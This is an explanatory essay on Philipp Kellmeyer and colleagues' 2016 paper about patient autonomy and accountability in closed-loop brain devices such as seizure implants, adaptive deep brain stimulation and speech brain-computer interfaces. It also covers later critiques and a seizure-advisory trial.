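# Philipp Kellmeyer on autonomy and accountability in closed-loop medical devices

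## Closed-loop devices and the 2016 paper

A closed-loop medical device measures some state of the body, acts on the measurement and measures again, so its output affects its next input. One example is an insulin pump that reads blood sugar and adjusts the dose. Another is an implanted defibrillator, which monitors the heart's rhythm and gives a shock when it turns dangerous. Open-loop devices lack this feedback. A conventional brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease sends the same pulses all day, whatever the patient's brain is doing, until a clinician changes the settings.

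Some closed-loop devices measure or stimulate the brain, which patients rely on to make decisions and speak. In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016) asked how these devices affect patients' autonomy, and who is accountable when one causes harm or fails to prevent it.

The seven authors (Philipp Kellmeyer, Thomas Cochrane, Oliver Müller, Christine Mitchell, Tonio Ball, Joseph Fins and Nikola Biller-Andorno) came from neurology, engineering, philosophy and bioethics. Their eleven-page article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* is a conceptual analysis with no new data. They set out criteria for agency, apply them to people and machines, and reason through cases. The main case is an epilepsy patient whose implant could either show her the risk of a coming seizure or act without alerting her.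 They acknowledge that they had little evidence to draw on, since most trials of implanted closed-loop devices had involved very few patients and researchers knew little about how those patients experienced their devices.

Kellmeyer and his co-authors argue that closed-loop devices can strengthen the autonomy of severely paralysed people by restoring communication or movement. But a device that learns has a limited autonomy too, because nobody can fully predict or control it, and handing decisions to it creates an accountability gap. A patient who receives the device's information and can act on it keeps more control, and also carries more of the responsibility. They want any rules to centre on informed consent and refusal, and propose that an international task force that includes patients' representatives write them.

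Kellmeyer worked on this technology himself. The author's note to *Mind the accountability gap*, his short summary of the paper for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, describes him as a neurologist and postdoctoral researcher at the University of Freiburg who was developing a wireless brain-computer interface (BCI) for severely paralysed patients. A BCI records brain activity and turns it into an output such as text or the movement of a robotic arm. Since September 2023 he has been junior professor for Responsible AI and Digital Health at the University of Mannheim, according to the university's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Philipp Kellmeyer, M.Phil.* He still heads a laboratory on human-technology interaction in Freiburg's neurosurgery department.

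### Two ways to close the loop

When a paralysed patient spells with a BCI, electrodes on her scalp or inside her skull record the activity of her neurons, an amplifier boosts the signal, and an algorithm translates it into a letter on a screen. The patient closes the loop by looking at the letter and, if it is wrong, trying again or selecting "delete". To do either, she produces different brain activity, which the electrodes record as the next input. A robotic arm works the same way, except that she watches and steers the arm.

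A seizure-control implant needs no such attention from her. Its electrodes record from the brain, and a small computer checks the recording for a pattern that tends to come before or at the start of a seizure. If the computer finds one, it sends a short electrical pulse into the tissue. The pulse changes the activity that the electrodes record next, and the computer checks again. The implant sends current back to the brain, whereas the speller only shows her a picture. A designer can add a visual signal to the implant, such as a warning light for seizure risk, but the loop runs without it.

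In their review *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, Lu and Miao (2026) distinguish between two easily confused tasks in such a device, decoding (estimating the brain's state) and control (deciding how to respond to it). A seizure implant does both. A speller decodes but leaves most of the control to the patient, which is one reason the same amount of machine learning can matter differently in the two devices.

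BCIs also differ in how they record brain activity. In 2016 most did so from outside the skull, either electrically, with electroencephalography (EEG), or indirectly, through changes in blood flow. Kellmeyer and his co-authors thought electrodes placed on the brain's surface or inserted into it were more promising, because they give a cleaner signal and carry more information per second.

### Fixed rules and learning algorithms

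The simplest controller works like a thermostat. The device stimulates whenever the strength of some brain signal, *x*, exceeds a limit, *θ*. Someone chooses *θ*, and it stays fixed until someone changes it. The adaptive algorithms that concern Kellmeyer and colleagues change *θ*, or the whole form of the rule, based on the data they collect. Two patients with identical implants could then end up with different rules that no engineer wrote. The authors think few people would credit a thermostat with any autonomy, and their argument about machine autonomy concerns controllers that learn.

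The term "adaptive" can be misleading because clinicians and manufacturers apply it to a stimulator whose output varies with the patient's brain activity, whether or not the device learns. Lu and Miao use "adaptive", "responsive" and "closed-loop" interchangeably. A thermostat is adaptive in this sense because it heats more on cold days, though the rule it follows stays the same. An intermediate case is a model that engineers train on data beforehand and then freeze. Its rule may be too complicated for anyone to read, but it does not change while the patient is using the device.

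### Who the devices are for

The 2016 paper considers several groups of patients. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys voluntary movement and in its late stages can leave a person locked in, unable to speak or move. A speller might allow them to keep communicating. The authors also hope for better communication in stroke patients who have lost language, and for restored movement in those who are severely paralysed but whose thinking is largely intact. They mention people in a minimally conscious state, who may be able to answer through a BCI when they cannot do so by other means. The stimulating loop is for epilepsy that drugs do not control. In the typical case described in Kellmeyer's blog post, the seizures start in a region that the patient needs for language, so a surgeon cannot simply remove it.

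The list has since narrowed for implants that decode speech. In *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, He, Siok and Wang (2026) name late-stage ALS, brainstem stroke, locked-in syndrome and selected cases of severe paralysis. They add that a suitable candidate should understand language, want to communicate, be able to formulate what to say, and get little help from ordinary communication aids. Those conditions would probably exclude most minimally conscious patients and many stroke patients whose language ability is damaged.

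### Where the devices stand in 2025 and 2026

The most established closed-loop brain implant is the RNS System, a responsive neurostimulator that the American company NeuroPace makes for epilepsy. A surgeon fixes the stimulator in the skull and runs electrodes to where seizures begin, or to the thalamus. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it as an add-on treatment for adults whose seizures start in one or two places and persist despite at least two drugs.

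According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, the device stimulates when it detects "previously identified patterns". NeuroPace's *RNS® System Programming Manual* (2026) describes one common detector, which measures the length of the line traced by the brain recording. Taller or faster waves make the line longer. The detector compares the length over the last few seconds (typically one to four) with a running average over the last minute or two, and fires if the difference exceeds a set percentage, typically between 37.5 and 100. The running average changes with the patient's brain activity, so the threshold isn't fixed, but the clinician programs the time windows and the percentage. Once the clinician has marked a pattern of interest, software proposes settings and simulates them on the patient's stored recordings. The clinician then accepts or changes them.

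The RNS System now includes a component that NeuroPace labels as AI. The "ECoG Assistant" sorts stored brain recordings in the online database into those that need review and those that do not. It can affect stimulation only if a clinician reads the result and reprograms the implant. The implant follows a fixed and known rule, but not every pulse is foreseeable because the signals it receives are unpredictable. NeuroPace warns that shop security gates and radio-frequency tags can produce signals resembling brain activity and so trigger stimulation that the patient did not need.

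The treatment seems to work well for many patients. Lu and Miao report a median 82% reduction in seizures after three years among 324 patients, but with no untreated group for comparison. The pivotal trial, which *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy* describes as randomized and double-blind, implanted the device in 191 adults but compared groups for only twelve weeks. In July 2026 the FDA told NeuroPace that its application to extend the treatment to drug-resistant idiopathic generalized epilepsy was not approvable in its current form, according to Quartr's *NeuroPace (NPCE) FDA announcement summary* (2026). NeuroPace (2026) said in its second-quarter results that it was preparing for a further meeting with the agency.

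On 24 February 2025, Medtronic (2025) announced FDA approval of its adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease. The electrodes, usually in the subthalamic nucleus, measure beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that tends to be strong when a patient is slow and stiff and to weaken when treatment works. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes. With a single threshold, stimulation responds quickly to bursts of beta longer than half a second. With dual thresholds, the device adjusts the current slowly, every two and a half to five minutes, to keep beta between a floor and a ceiling. Typical settings put the ceiling 20% of the signal's range below its peak and the floor 20% above its baseline.

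Clinicians set these thresholds and must keep readjusting them, because beta activity drifts with medication and with the disease. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) put eight patients on the commercial dual-threshold system, and six chose to stay on it. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* that getting to that point took seven adjustment sessions on average. They also show a recording in which beta activity drifted outside its thresholds over some weeks, for unknown reasons, and the stimulation went wrong as a result. This system needed a clinician to adjust its thresholds, whereas one that learned might have adjusted them itself.

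Research systems are fairly similar. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, a trial of stimulation timed to each step, researchers took thresholds from a data-driven simulation, then adjusted them by up to 10% while monitoring the stimulation as the patient walked. They did this over an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each. Koeglsperger and colleagues list AI-driven control among the field's longer-term goals.

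The largest test of the Medtronic approach enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) report in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* that 91% met the trial's goal with dual thresholds and 79% with a single threshold. The goal was modest. Participants met it if they lost less than two hours a day of well-controlled time compared with continuous stimulation, and the investigators set the two-hour limit after the fact. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the adaptive mode is tolerable, but weaker evidence that it is better than continuous stimulation.

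Speech BCIs continue to learn after implantation. A decoder has to learn how each patient's brain produces speech, since many decoders still do not transfer between people. With needle electrodes in the cortex, the signals shift enough over time that teams often have to recalibrate. The rule that turns brain activity into words therefore comes from the patient's data and changes, though much of this learning happens in sessions supervised by researchers and is less autonomous than the adaptation envisioned in the 2016 paper.

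Progress has been quick. According to He and colleagues, the best result in a 2015 study was a word error rate of about 25% with a ten-word vocabulary. In 2020 another team reached about 3% in its best participant, on a closed set of fifty sentences. Participants in both studies read aloud, which the eventual users cannot do, and He and colleagues say clinical translation is still limited. BCIs for stroke rehabilitation also rely on machine learning to recognise an intended movement and trigger muscle stimulation or an exoskeleton. The average advantage Lu and Miao cite is small, at 3.26 points on a standard 66-point scale of arm function.

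The implants that stimulate the brain without the patient's involvement therefore follow rules that clinicians set, while the devices that learn are mostly ones whose output the patient can see. In 2016 the authors worried most about nearly the opposite case, a seizure implant that stimulates the brain as it draws its own inferences. Many speech BCIs now use a language model, which favours likely word sequences, to correct the decoder's guesses. This reduces errors, but some of the words on the screen may come more from the model than from the patient, and He and colleagues count the question of "who said what" among the field's new problems.

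## When a device shares in a decision

To ask whether a device can share in a decision, Kellmeyer and colleagues propose four criteria for autonomy that could apply to a machine as well as a person. An autonomous agent must interact with objects or other agents, have a reliable capacity to make decisions, originate some of its actions, and act in accord with its beliefs.

Some patients fail the third criterion. A minimally conscious patient who answers questions through a BCI may be unable to start an action or fully explain one. She can still react to a proposal with something like assent or dissent, and Kellmeyer and his coauthors want to grant her some autonomy on that basis. They therefore use a separate working definition for persons, in which autonomy arises when someone experiences her motive and her action as matching, and so feels that she is the agent. Ideally the action also fits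 her lasting character and values, which requires enough memory and a continuing identity.

Some minimally conscious patients will not have that much memory, so the definition may still exclude some of the people the authors had in mind. It may also be too broad, because a feeling of agency can mislead. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator left him in a manic state that drugs could not control. While the stimulator was on, he counted as mentally incompetent. A manic person may well feel that he is doing exactly what he wants. Only the clause about lasting character would count against this man's autonomy, and the authors qualify that clause with "ideally".

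### From the thermostat to the learning implant

A machine can easily meet the first three criteria. A seizure implant, for example, interacts with the brain, applies a decision procedure and delivers a pulse. The fourth criterion, belief, is harder to meet. Kellmeyer and colleagues agree that a thermostat is too simple and predictable for us to say it "believes" the room is too hot when it turns on the air conditioning. They think the word fits much better once a system learns and its behaviour is no longer fully predictable. If such a system has something like beliefs, it meets the fourth criterion and has a limited degree of agency.

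They describe this with a phrase borrowed from engineers, "decisional space". A device occupies none of that space if engineers have fixed every response in advance, but an implant that draws its own inferences from brain recordings and stimulates accordingly occupies some of it. They say such an implant "chose" its response, because no engineer specified it.

Unpredictability alone isn't enough to show that a device is autonomous. An implant that fired whenever a fair coin landed heads would be unpredictable and uncontrollable, but not autonomous in any interesting sense. A fixed rule can also produce surprises, as when a shop's security gate sets off a NeuroPace stimulator. And a friend who always keeps her promises is highly predictable but no less autonomous. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. If an engineer built a simulator that could predict every pulse, the implant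 would lose its autonomy by this test, although nothing inside it had changed.

The coin fails the criteria of Kellmeyer and his co-authors because it has no reliable capacity for decisions and nothing like a belief. An adaptive implant differs from the coin because it learns. It carries a model of the patient's brain activity, revises the model when new recordings contradict it, and uses it to pursue a target such as fewer seizures. The model can be wrong about the patient and evidence can correct it, which is at least part of what people mean by a belief. On this reading, the implant's autonomy depends on its learning, and unpredictability is a common result of that learning. Kellmeyer and his co-authors go further and grant some autonomy to any system whose behaviour the engineer cannot predict "with absolute precision". They don't discuss frozen models, which may be just as hard to predict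 although they have stopped learning.

Kellmeyer and his co-authors raise one objection themselves. A programmer decides how much the device may decide, which they call the "meta-autonomy" of design, and one could argue that this leaves the engineer accountable however freely the device behaves. They say the deeper question of whether such a system can ever be fully autonomous has no bearing on their thesis. They seem to dismiss that question too quickly. Being shaped by someone else proves little, since parents and teachers shape children who then make their own decisions. But a grown child can reject what her parents wanted for her, whereas an engineer chooses a seizure implant's goal as well as how much it may decide, and the implant cannot assess whether reducing seizures is worth the side effects.

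The same gap explains an inconsistency over moral agency. Kellmeyer and his co-authors write that adaptive decision-making "certainly seems to satisfy our criteria for moral agency", but soon afterwards say that a system is comparable to a person only at the level of agency, and that autonomy in a broader sense includes reflecting on the moral implications of an action. None of the four criteria mentions right and wrong, reasons, or the ability to answer for what one has done, so meeting them cannot make anything a moral agent. Dropping the word "moral" from the first statement would resolve the inconsistency while changing little else in the argument. In fact, the accountability gap depends on the weaker claim, because a device that was a moral agent could be a candidate for the blame.

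### The speller

Kellmeyer and his co-authors explain shared autonomy through the case of a patient with ALS who can no longer move even her eyes and spells through a brain-computer interface. The signal is noisy, so a learning algorithm helps select the letters, and the patient then approves or rejects the result. They compare the algorithm to autocorrect on a phone, which can save time or cause unease by guessing what someone meant to write. They conclude that the arrangement strengthens her autonomy even though she has handed over part of the spelling, because without it she could take no part in decisions about her own care.

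Researchers have since added much stronger predictive models. Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, apply language models to a type of speller that detects the brain's response when the letter the user wants flashes. The most extensive record of daily use comes from a speech BCI. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed one man with ALS who had 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. As he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English speech sound he is attempting. Language models turn those estimates into likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the candidate sentences and the software displays the highest-scoring one.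 He can correct it, rates its accuracy, and decides whether the computer reads it aloud.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. The system produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. By his own ratings, 53.3% of the sentences were right immediately. He corrected another 12.9%, rated 26.1% mostly correct, and marked the remaining 8% or so incorrect. When researchers gave him sentences to copy, accuracy reached 99.2%.

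In one sense he had the final control that Kellmeyer and colleagues recommended in 2016. The software also retrained the decoder on sentences he had marked as correct, a use of his approval that they had not described. But he let about a quarter of the sentences stand with known errors, presumably because fixing them all takes effort. Some errors were also fluent. A listener could not have told that anything was wrong with "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated only mostly correct. Card and colleagues measured accuracy and did not report how many words came from the language model, so their results can't show who authored a given sentence.

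Approval also protects against words the patient never tried to say. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing speech can falsely activate a BCI.

### One agent or two, and whose gain is whose loss

Kellmeyer and colleagues leave open whether patient and device form one autonomous entity or two, each with perhaps only some of the privileges and duties of autonomy. Either way, they worry that the patient's autonomy may shrink as the device's grows. They also say that shared autonomy can strengthen the patient, which is consistent with that worry if "autonomy" means more than one thing.

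Engineers often define shared autonomy by a formula in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common version:

final command = (1 − *α*) × human command + *α* × machine command

At *α* = 0 the person has full control, and at *α* = 1 the machine does. Some systems raise *α* as their estimate of what the user wants becomes more certain. The two weights add up to one, so giving the machine more influence leaves the person with less. But the formula describes influence over a single movement, and someone can lose influence over the path of a robotic arm while gaining the ability to drink when she likes.

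Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested how the blend feels by asking 24 people to steer a robotic arm towards a can with a joystick. They blended the direction of each movement with the machine's own choice at five values of *α* from 0 to 1. After each of these trials, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". As *α* rose, the arm took shorter paths and participants felt less agency. Longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of agency (0.52). In some trials with a high *α*, though, the path was close to the shortest possible and the participant still rated their agency above neutral.

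This is fairly direct evidence for the worry raised in 2016, because Kellmeyer and his colleagues tie personal autonomy to the feeling of agency. Its main weakness is that the participants came from the general public, were mostly under 25, and used a joystick rather than a BCI. Collier and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to disabled users, and cite other experiments in which more automation improved the sense of agency. They also cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injury, who were on average more satisfied with steering an arm by hand than with full automation, although automation took much less effort.

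The balance can look different for someone who can barely control the device alone. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles built a BCI that reads brain activity from outside the skull and adds an AI "co-pilot", which UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes as helping to infer what the user wants. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, healthy participants using the co-pilot hit targets with a cursor at 2.1 times their unaided rate, and one paralysed participant did so at 3.9 times. The paralysed participant could not pick up and place blocks with a robotic arm unaided, and so had little control over that task to lose, but completed it 93% of the time with the co-pilot. These figures measure performance, and a person could move every block successfully without feeling in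 control.

Other designs let users choose how much control to give the machine. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which people either steer a robot directly with brain signals or specify a goal and leave the planning to the machine. Greater machine autonomy lowered their workload without reducing accuracy. Letting a machine plan how to reach a goal gives up a quite different kind of control from letting it choose the goal.

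### Richter's three levels

Richter, a philosopher at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, bases an objection to the 2016 argument on that difference. The objection uses three levels of autonomy from the German philosopher Christoph Hubig.

- **Operational autonomy** is freedom to select the means to a given objective. A driver-assistance system in a car has it.
- **Strategic autonomy** is freedom to select or rank objectives within a wider framework of goals. A self-driving car that chooses a detour because of traffic has it.
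- **Moral autonomy** is the capacity to recognise a principle as one's own reason for acting.

Richter argues that devices can have only operational and strategic autonomy. A device has dispositions, which people can describe completely by saying what it would do under various conditions. Describing a person as an agent also takes words such as "commitment", "entitlement" and "responsibility", and Richter, following the American philosopher Robert Brandom, holds that no account of dispositions can replace them. Moral autonomy also requires at least two beings who recognise each other as autonomous. A device can track its user and predict her behaviour, but it cannot take part in this mutual recognition or refuse to act because it wants something else.

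The levels determine what people may delegate. They can delegate responsibility for operational matters almost completely, within limits, and for strategic matters partly, provided that someone can still intervene. They should never delegate moral responsibility. Richter accepts delegation to a BCI as long as it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy, and agrees that a more autonomous device need not mean a less autonomous patient. Problems arise when a device picks or reorders goals in ways that the patient cannot understand, challenge or interrupt. Richter imagines a woman whose implant treats her depression automatically. At a funeral, where sadness is appropriate, the implant has no information about the occasion and may use stimulation to end her sadness.

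By this standard, the speller is a poor example of shared autonomy. Richter says it makes no decisions, because "otherwise, it would choose the letters". It reacts to the patient's input and improves with training, so it only assists her at the operational level. Calling this "shared autonomy" obscures more important distinctions. Richter does accept "a certain kind" of shared autonomy for a seizure implant, because the patient does not consent to each activation.

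Kellmeyer and his co-authors could accept much of this. They already deny that a device reflects morally, and Richter's third level is close to their "broader sense" of autonomy. They also have a good reply about the speller, since the algorithm in their example helps to choose the letters, and in the speech BCI a language model ranks whole sentences. Richter's own definition of operational autonomy includes selecting means, so a speller that selects letters makes decisions of that modest kind. Means and ends are also hard to separate in language. Correcting "teh" to "the" serves what the patient wants to say, but replacing an unusual word with a common one can change it.

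The seizure implant gives the 2016 authors a second reply. Richter places both the speller and the implant's automatic functioning at the operational level, yet calls only the implant's autonomy shared, so the levels cannot explain the difference. The two cases differ in whether the patient approves each output, which the 2016 authors emphasise. Richter's criticism of their vocabulary still has force, because the levels distinguish a patient who has delegated her spelling from one who has delegated her goals, while the term "shared autonomy" alone does not.

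### Hybrid agency and "cyberbilities"

Oliver Müller, one of the 2016 authors, later took the opposite position from Richter. In *AI-Supported Brain–Computer Interfaces and the Emergence of 'Cyberbilities'*, a chapter of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, he and Essmann argue that it is too simple to see the device as merely assisting its user. They call this the "compensatory view" and find it in the work of the philosopher Walter Glannon. On that view, paralysis breaks the causal chain from intention to movement, and the BCI bridges the gap as a tool the user controls.

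Their first objection is that using a BCI changes the brain, rather than just reading intentions that are already there. Over a long training period, the user learns to produce signals that the decoder can read, while the decoder learns from her. A small patch of cortex must do work that the whole nervous system normally shares, and the system reorganises around it. The second objection, which they take from the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, is that delegation spreads from the execution of an action to its monitoring, and finally to some of the choice of goals. A search engine, for instance, ranks the pages it finds, which affects what its user looks for next.

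Essmann and Mueller call the result "hybrid agency", meaning agency distributed across human and neurotechnological elements. When they address whether there is one agent or two, they describe a constellation of people, machines and programs. For a BCI-controlled prosthesis, this includes the surgeons, engineers and funders. Their account fairly describes how much a single movement depends on. But if everything that contributes to an action shares in the agency, the concept no longer distinguishes the patient who wanted to move her arm from the funder that paid for the prosthesis.

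A "cyberbility" is a real opportunity for well-being that arises from hybrid agency. The term adapts the "capabilities" of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well a person's life is going by what she is actually able to do and be. If a paralysed woman can steer her wheelchair with a BCI, steering is a skill, and the chance it gives her to attend a wedding is part of the cyberbility. A tentative list of five covers autonomy, embodiment, understanding of the device, social life and political participation. The item on autonomy concerns how far a person experiences her behaviour as willed and self-endorsed rather than coerced or covertly directed.

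That test suits the speller, since a patient can endorse a sentence that an algorithm helped to write, much as a politician can endorse a speechwriter's draft. But it has the same weakness as the 2016 definition, because a patient may sincerely endorse a sentence she would not have produced. Unlike the politician, who knows that someone else wrote the draft, she may not realize how much the algorithm contributed.

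Essmann and Mueller acknowledge that hybrid agency can involve trade-offs. A wheelchair that drives itself to the office gives its user mobility and an income but takes away some of the planning and control of her movements. They think she might reasonably accept that. The trade-off might become unacceptable if a device strongly influenced her decisions or the way she forms intentions. They consider where that point lies to be an ethical, legal and political question that engineers cannot settle by measurement.

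## Does keeping patients in the loop make them more autonomous?

A patient can accept or resist what a device does only if she knows about it. Kellmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with their epilepsy patient, whose implant could have either of two settings. In one, it stimulates without alerting her, so she makes no decision and is out of the loop. In the other, she sees a "traffic light" that is green for a low risk of seizure, yellow for medium and red for high. Kellmeyer's blog post adds an alarm tone for a seizure that is already developing. On yellow or red she can get off her bicycle or climb down from a ladder, which keeps her in the loop.

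### Silence or a traffic light

Kellmeyer and his co-authors argue that the light gives the patient as much knowledge as possible about her own condition, and so more autonomy over her seizures. In return, she has to act on the warnings and put safety first. The silent setting is more convenient, and Kellmeyer writes in the blog post that some patients may care more about not being constantly reminded of their illness than about feeling in charge. The 2016 paper cites interviews with epilepsy patients, whose acceptance of such a system depended on whether it noticeably disrupted their routines. According to the paper, someone who chooses silence for that reason is ceding some of her autonomy, or "perhaps delegating" it. Kellmeyer and his co-authors thought there was too little evidence to say which setting patients would prefer.

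Being in the loop covers both information and control over the device, and a patient can have one without the other. The traffic light gives her information she can use to decide whether to climb the ladder, but the implant still controls the pulse. If the pulse works well, it will prevent many of the seizures the red light warns of, so she gains less from interrupting what she is doing.

In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine an implant with an app that shows the patient each intervention and lets her veto it. One fictional patient, Maria, gains control over her life this way. Another, Maya, finds the warnings almost as incapacitating as her seizures, and after discussing this with her doctors she switches the implant to a "Stealth Mode" that treats her without telling her. Kiener and Douglas take autonomy to mean making and carrying out decisions that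 fit one's own values, and by that standard Maya may be more autonomous out of the loop. They would always tell patients what the implant does in general ("type transparency"), but report individual interventions ("token transparency") only when this helps that patient.

Their distinction helps with a worry about consent in the 2016 paper. Kellmeyer and his co-authors suggest that a treatment may no longer be morally justified if a patient who could consent lacks the information she needs to do so. Maya knows what her implant does, though not when, and she can still withdraw. An implant that learns makes consent harder, because its general behaviour may change after she has agreed to it. Someone would then have to tell her about the change, even if she never wants to be told about individual pulses.

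### A trial of the warning light

Maya is fictional, but researchers in Melbourne had already tested something close to the traffic light. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which 15 people who had between two and twelve disabling seizures a month received an implant. Electrodes on the brain's surface sent recordings to a hand-held unit, whose lights showed a high (red), moderate (white) or low (blue) risk of a seizure. The system did not stimulate the brain, so patients had to respond themselves, for instance by taking medication or moving somewhere safe.

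*Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) describes how the manufacturer, NeuroVista, built the algorithm. It could calculate 288 features of the recordings, and training narrowed these to the 16 that worked best for each patient. For many patients, the algorithm needed retraining about every four months.

Patients received advice only if their algorithm did better than chance and the red light would have caught more than 65% of their seizures. Eleven of the 15 patients qualified, with estimates from 65% to 100%. Three patients' algorithms did not meet these criteria, and one patient had the device removed before there was enough data.

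Results varied more between patients once they could see the lights. DiLorenzo and colleagues reproduce the trial's figures for the ten people who completed four months of advice. On average, 66% of a patient's seizures occurred under a red light (range 18% to 100%). The red light was on 23% of the time on average, or about five and a half hours a day (range 3% to 41%).

Both figures matter, because a light that was always red would catch every seizure. A light that turned red at random 23% of the time would catch roughly 23% of them, so the average patient's light did much better than chance. One woman's light was red 3% of the time and caught all her seizures, though she had only three. Another woman's light was red 11% of the time and caught 18% of her seizures. Her hourly seizure rate was slightly lower under red than under white.

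The red light could raise many false alarms even if it was on for every seizure. Over 19 days, one patient had three seizures, all while the red light was on, but the light came on eight times, so at least five warnings were not followed by a seizure. The blue light may increase a patient's freedom more than the red one, since it indicates when she can swim or go out alone. Only five of the ten patients had it, but for them it was right 98% to 100% of the time.

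Cook and colleagues found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life after four months of advice. With so few patients, they could easily have missed a real benefit. The interviews also suggest that some patients reacted in opposite ways, which averages can obscure.

### What six patients said

In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four felt more confident or in control. One of them said he could "push on and do what I wanted to do", which for him included playing cricket. Kiener and Douglas, quoting an earlier paper by Gilbert, give what is almost certainly the same remark as "push on or off". That makes it sound as if he controlled the device, but he seems to have meant that he could get on with his life.

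A fifth patient ignored the signals. The sixth said the device was "always beeping and always red", that she felt she had no control, and that she became depressed. She had been depressed before, and had coped with epilepsy partly by pretending it did not exist. "Always" was probably an exaggeration, since nobody in the trial's four-month results spent more than 41% of the time with the red signal on, though that is still almost ten hours a day.

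Her account shows that more information does not always make a patient feel more in control. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the device caused her depression. The four positive accounts have the same limits. If the six patients had been a random sample of future users, the true share who felt more in control could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. But they were volunteers for experimental brain surgery, so the uncertainty is even wider than that range suggests. None of them had tried a silent stimulator, so we can't tell from their accounts which of Kellmeyer's two settings is better.

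The interviews also record feelings, which can be a poor guide to autonomy. One woman said that the device "became me" and that "nothing could stop me". She could make decisions without worrying about a seizure, and bake and bathe safely. By the 2016 paper's definition, which is based on the feeling of agency, she may have been the most autonomous of the six. But Gilbert and colleagues associate the remark "nothing could stop me" with a distorted view of one's own abilities, and acknowledge that first-person accounts can't show whether such a view is accurate. Richter adds that when a patient and an interviewer talk about "autonomy", one may mean independence and the other self-determination.

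Gilbert and colleagues suggest that, until more is known, doctors may decline to implant such devices in people who already struggle with how their illness fits their self-image. Evidence mainly from one patient is weak support for this suggestion. Letting her turn off the warning lights would be less drastic, although an implant that only gives warnings would then be of little use to her. With an implant that delivers stimulation, she could turn off the warnings and still get the treatment.

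### Relying on the light instead of deliberating

In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation*, Gilbert, O'Brien and Cook (2018) use the same trial to examine what patients risk by being in the loop, while accepting that it can improve their quality of life. According to the summary in *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* (Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2021), one risk is that a patient who relies too heavily on the device's information in effect hands her decisions over to it. For example, a cyclist might get off whenever the device shows a red light, without considering how she feels or how often the light has been wrong, even though she still has the final say.

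Ligthart and colleagues write about devices for convicted offenders, but their analysis of autonomy applies to patients too. The cyclist has lost some autonomy if it means freedom from control by other people or by algorithms, but she may have gained some if it means control over the course of her life, because she can now cycle. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) have since discussed interference alongside agency in *Closed-loop neurotechnologies, agency and mental interference*.

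A patient can rely on a forecast and still be autonomous, just as people can when they plan picnics around weather reports. It matters more whether the advice is good enough to rely on and whether the patient would do better without it. Many patients in the Melbourne trial knew little about their own seizures. One estimated that she had seven a month, but her implant recorded about 127, many of them at night. Without the device, she would have judged her risk from a badly mistaken estimate.

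The woman whose red light caught only 18% of her seizures, though, would have been wrong to rely on it. By thinking about her experience, she might have learned to disregard the red light and trust the blue one, which was 98% reliable for her. So the over-reliance argument is strongest where a device is inaccurate and the patient has no easy way to find out. Showing patients their own light's record of hits and false alarms would help them judge how far to trust it.

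Giving patients control over the stimulation carries a different risk. Kiener and Douglas imagine Daniel, who is as fully in the loop as a patient can be. He finds a setting that makes him profoundly calm and keeps turning it up until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. They also describe an implant that gives a student a strong urge to rest when a seizure threatens. The urge leaves him little chance to deliberate, yet they argue that the implant could increase his autonomy overall if it frees him from seizures he would otherwise fail to prevent. Someone who values deliberation for its own sake could reasonably disagree, since the implant works by making the student want to rest.

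### When the alternative is constant stimulation

The traffic-light example compares a silent device with an informative one, but for many people with Parkinson's disease, the practical alternative to a closed-loop stimulator is one that runs constantly. *Closed-Loop Medical Devices Might Reduce Iatrogenic Loss of Autonomous Action Selection* (2017), a three-page reply to the 2016 paper, appeared in the same journal. "Iatrogenic" means caused by treatment, so the title suggests that closed-loop devices might reduce the harm treatment does to patients' ability to choose their own actions.

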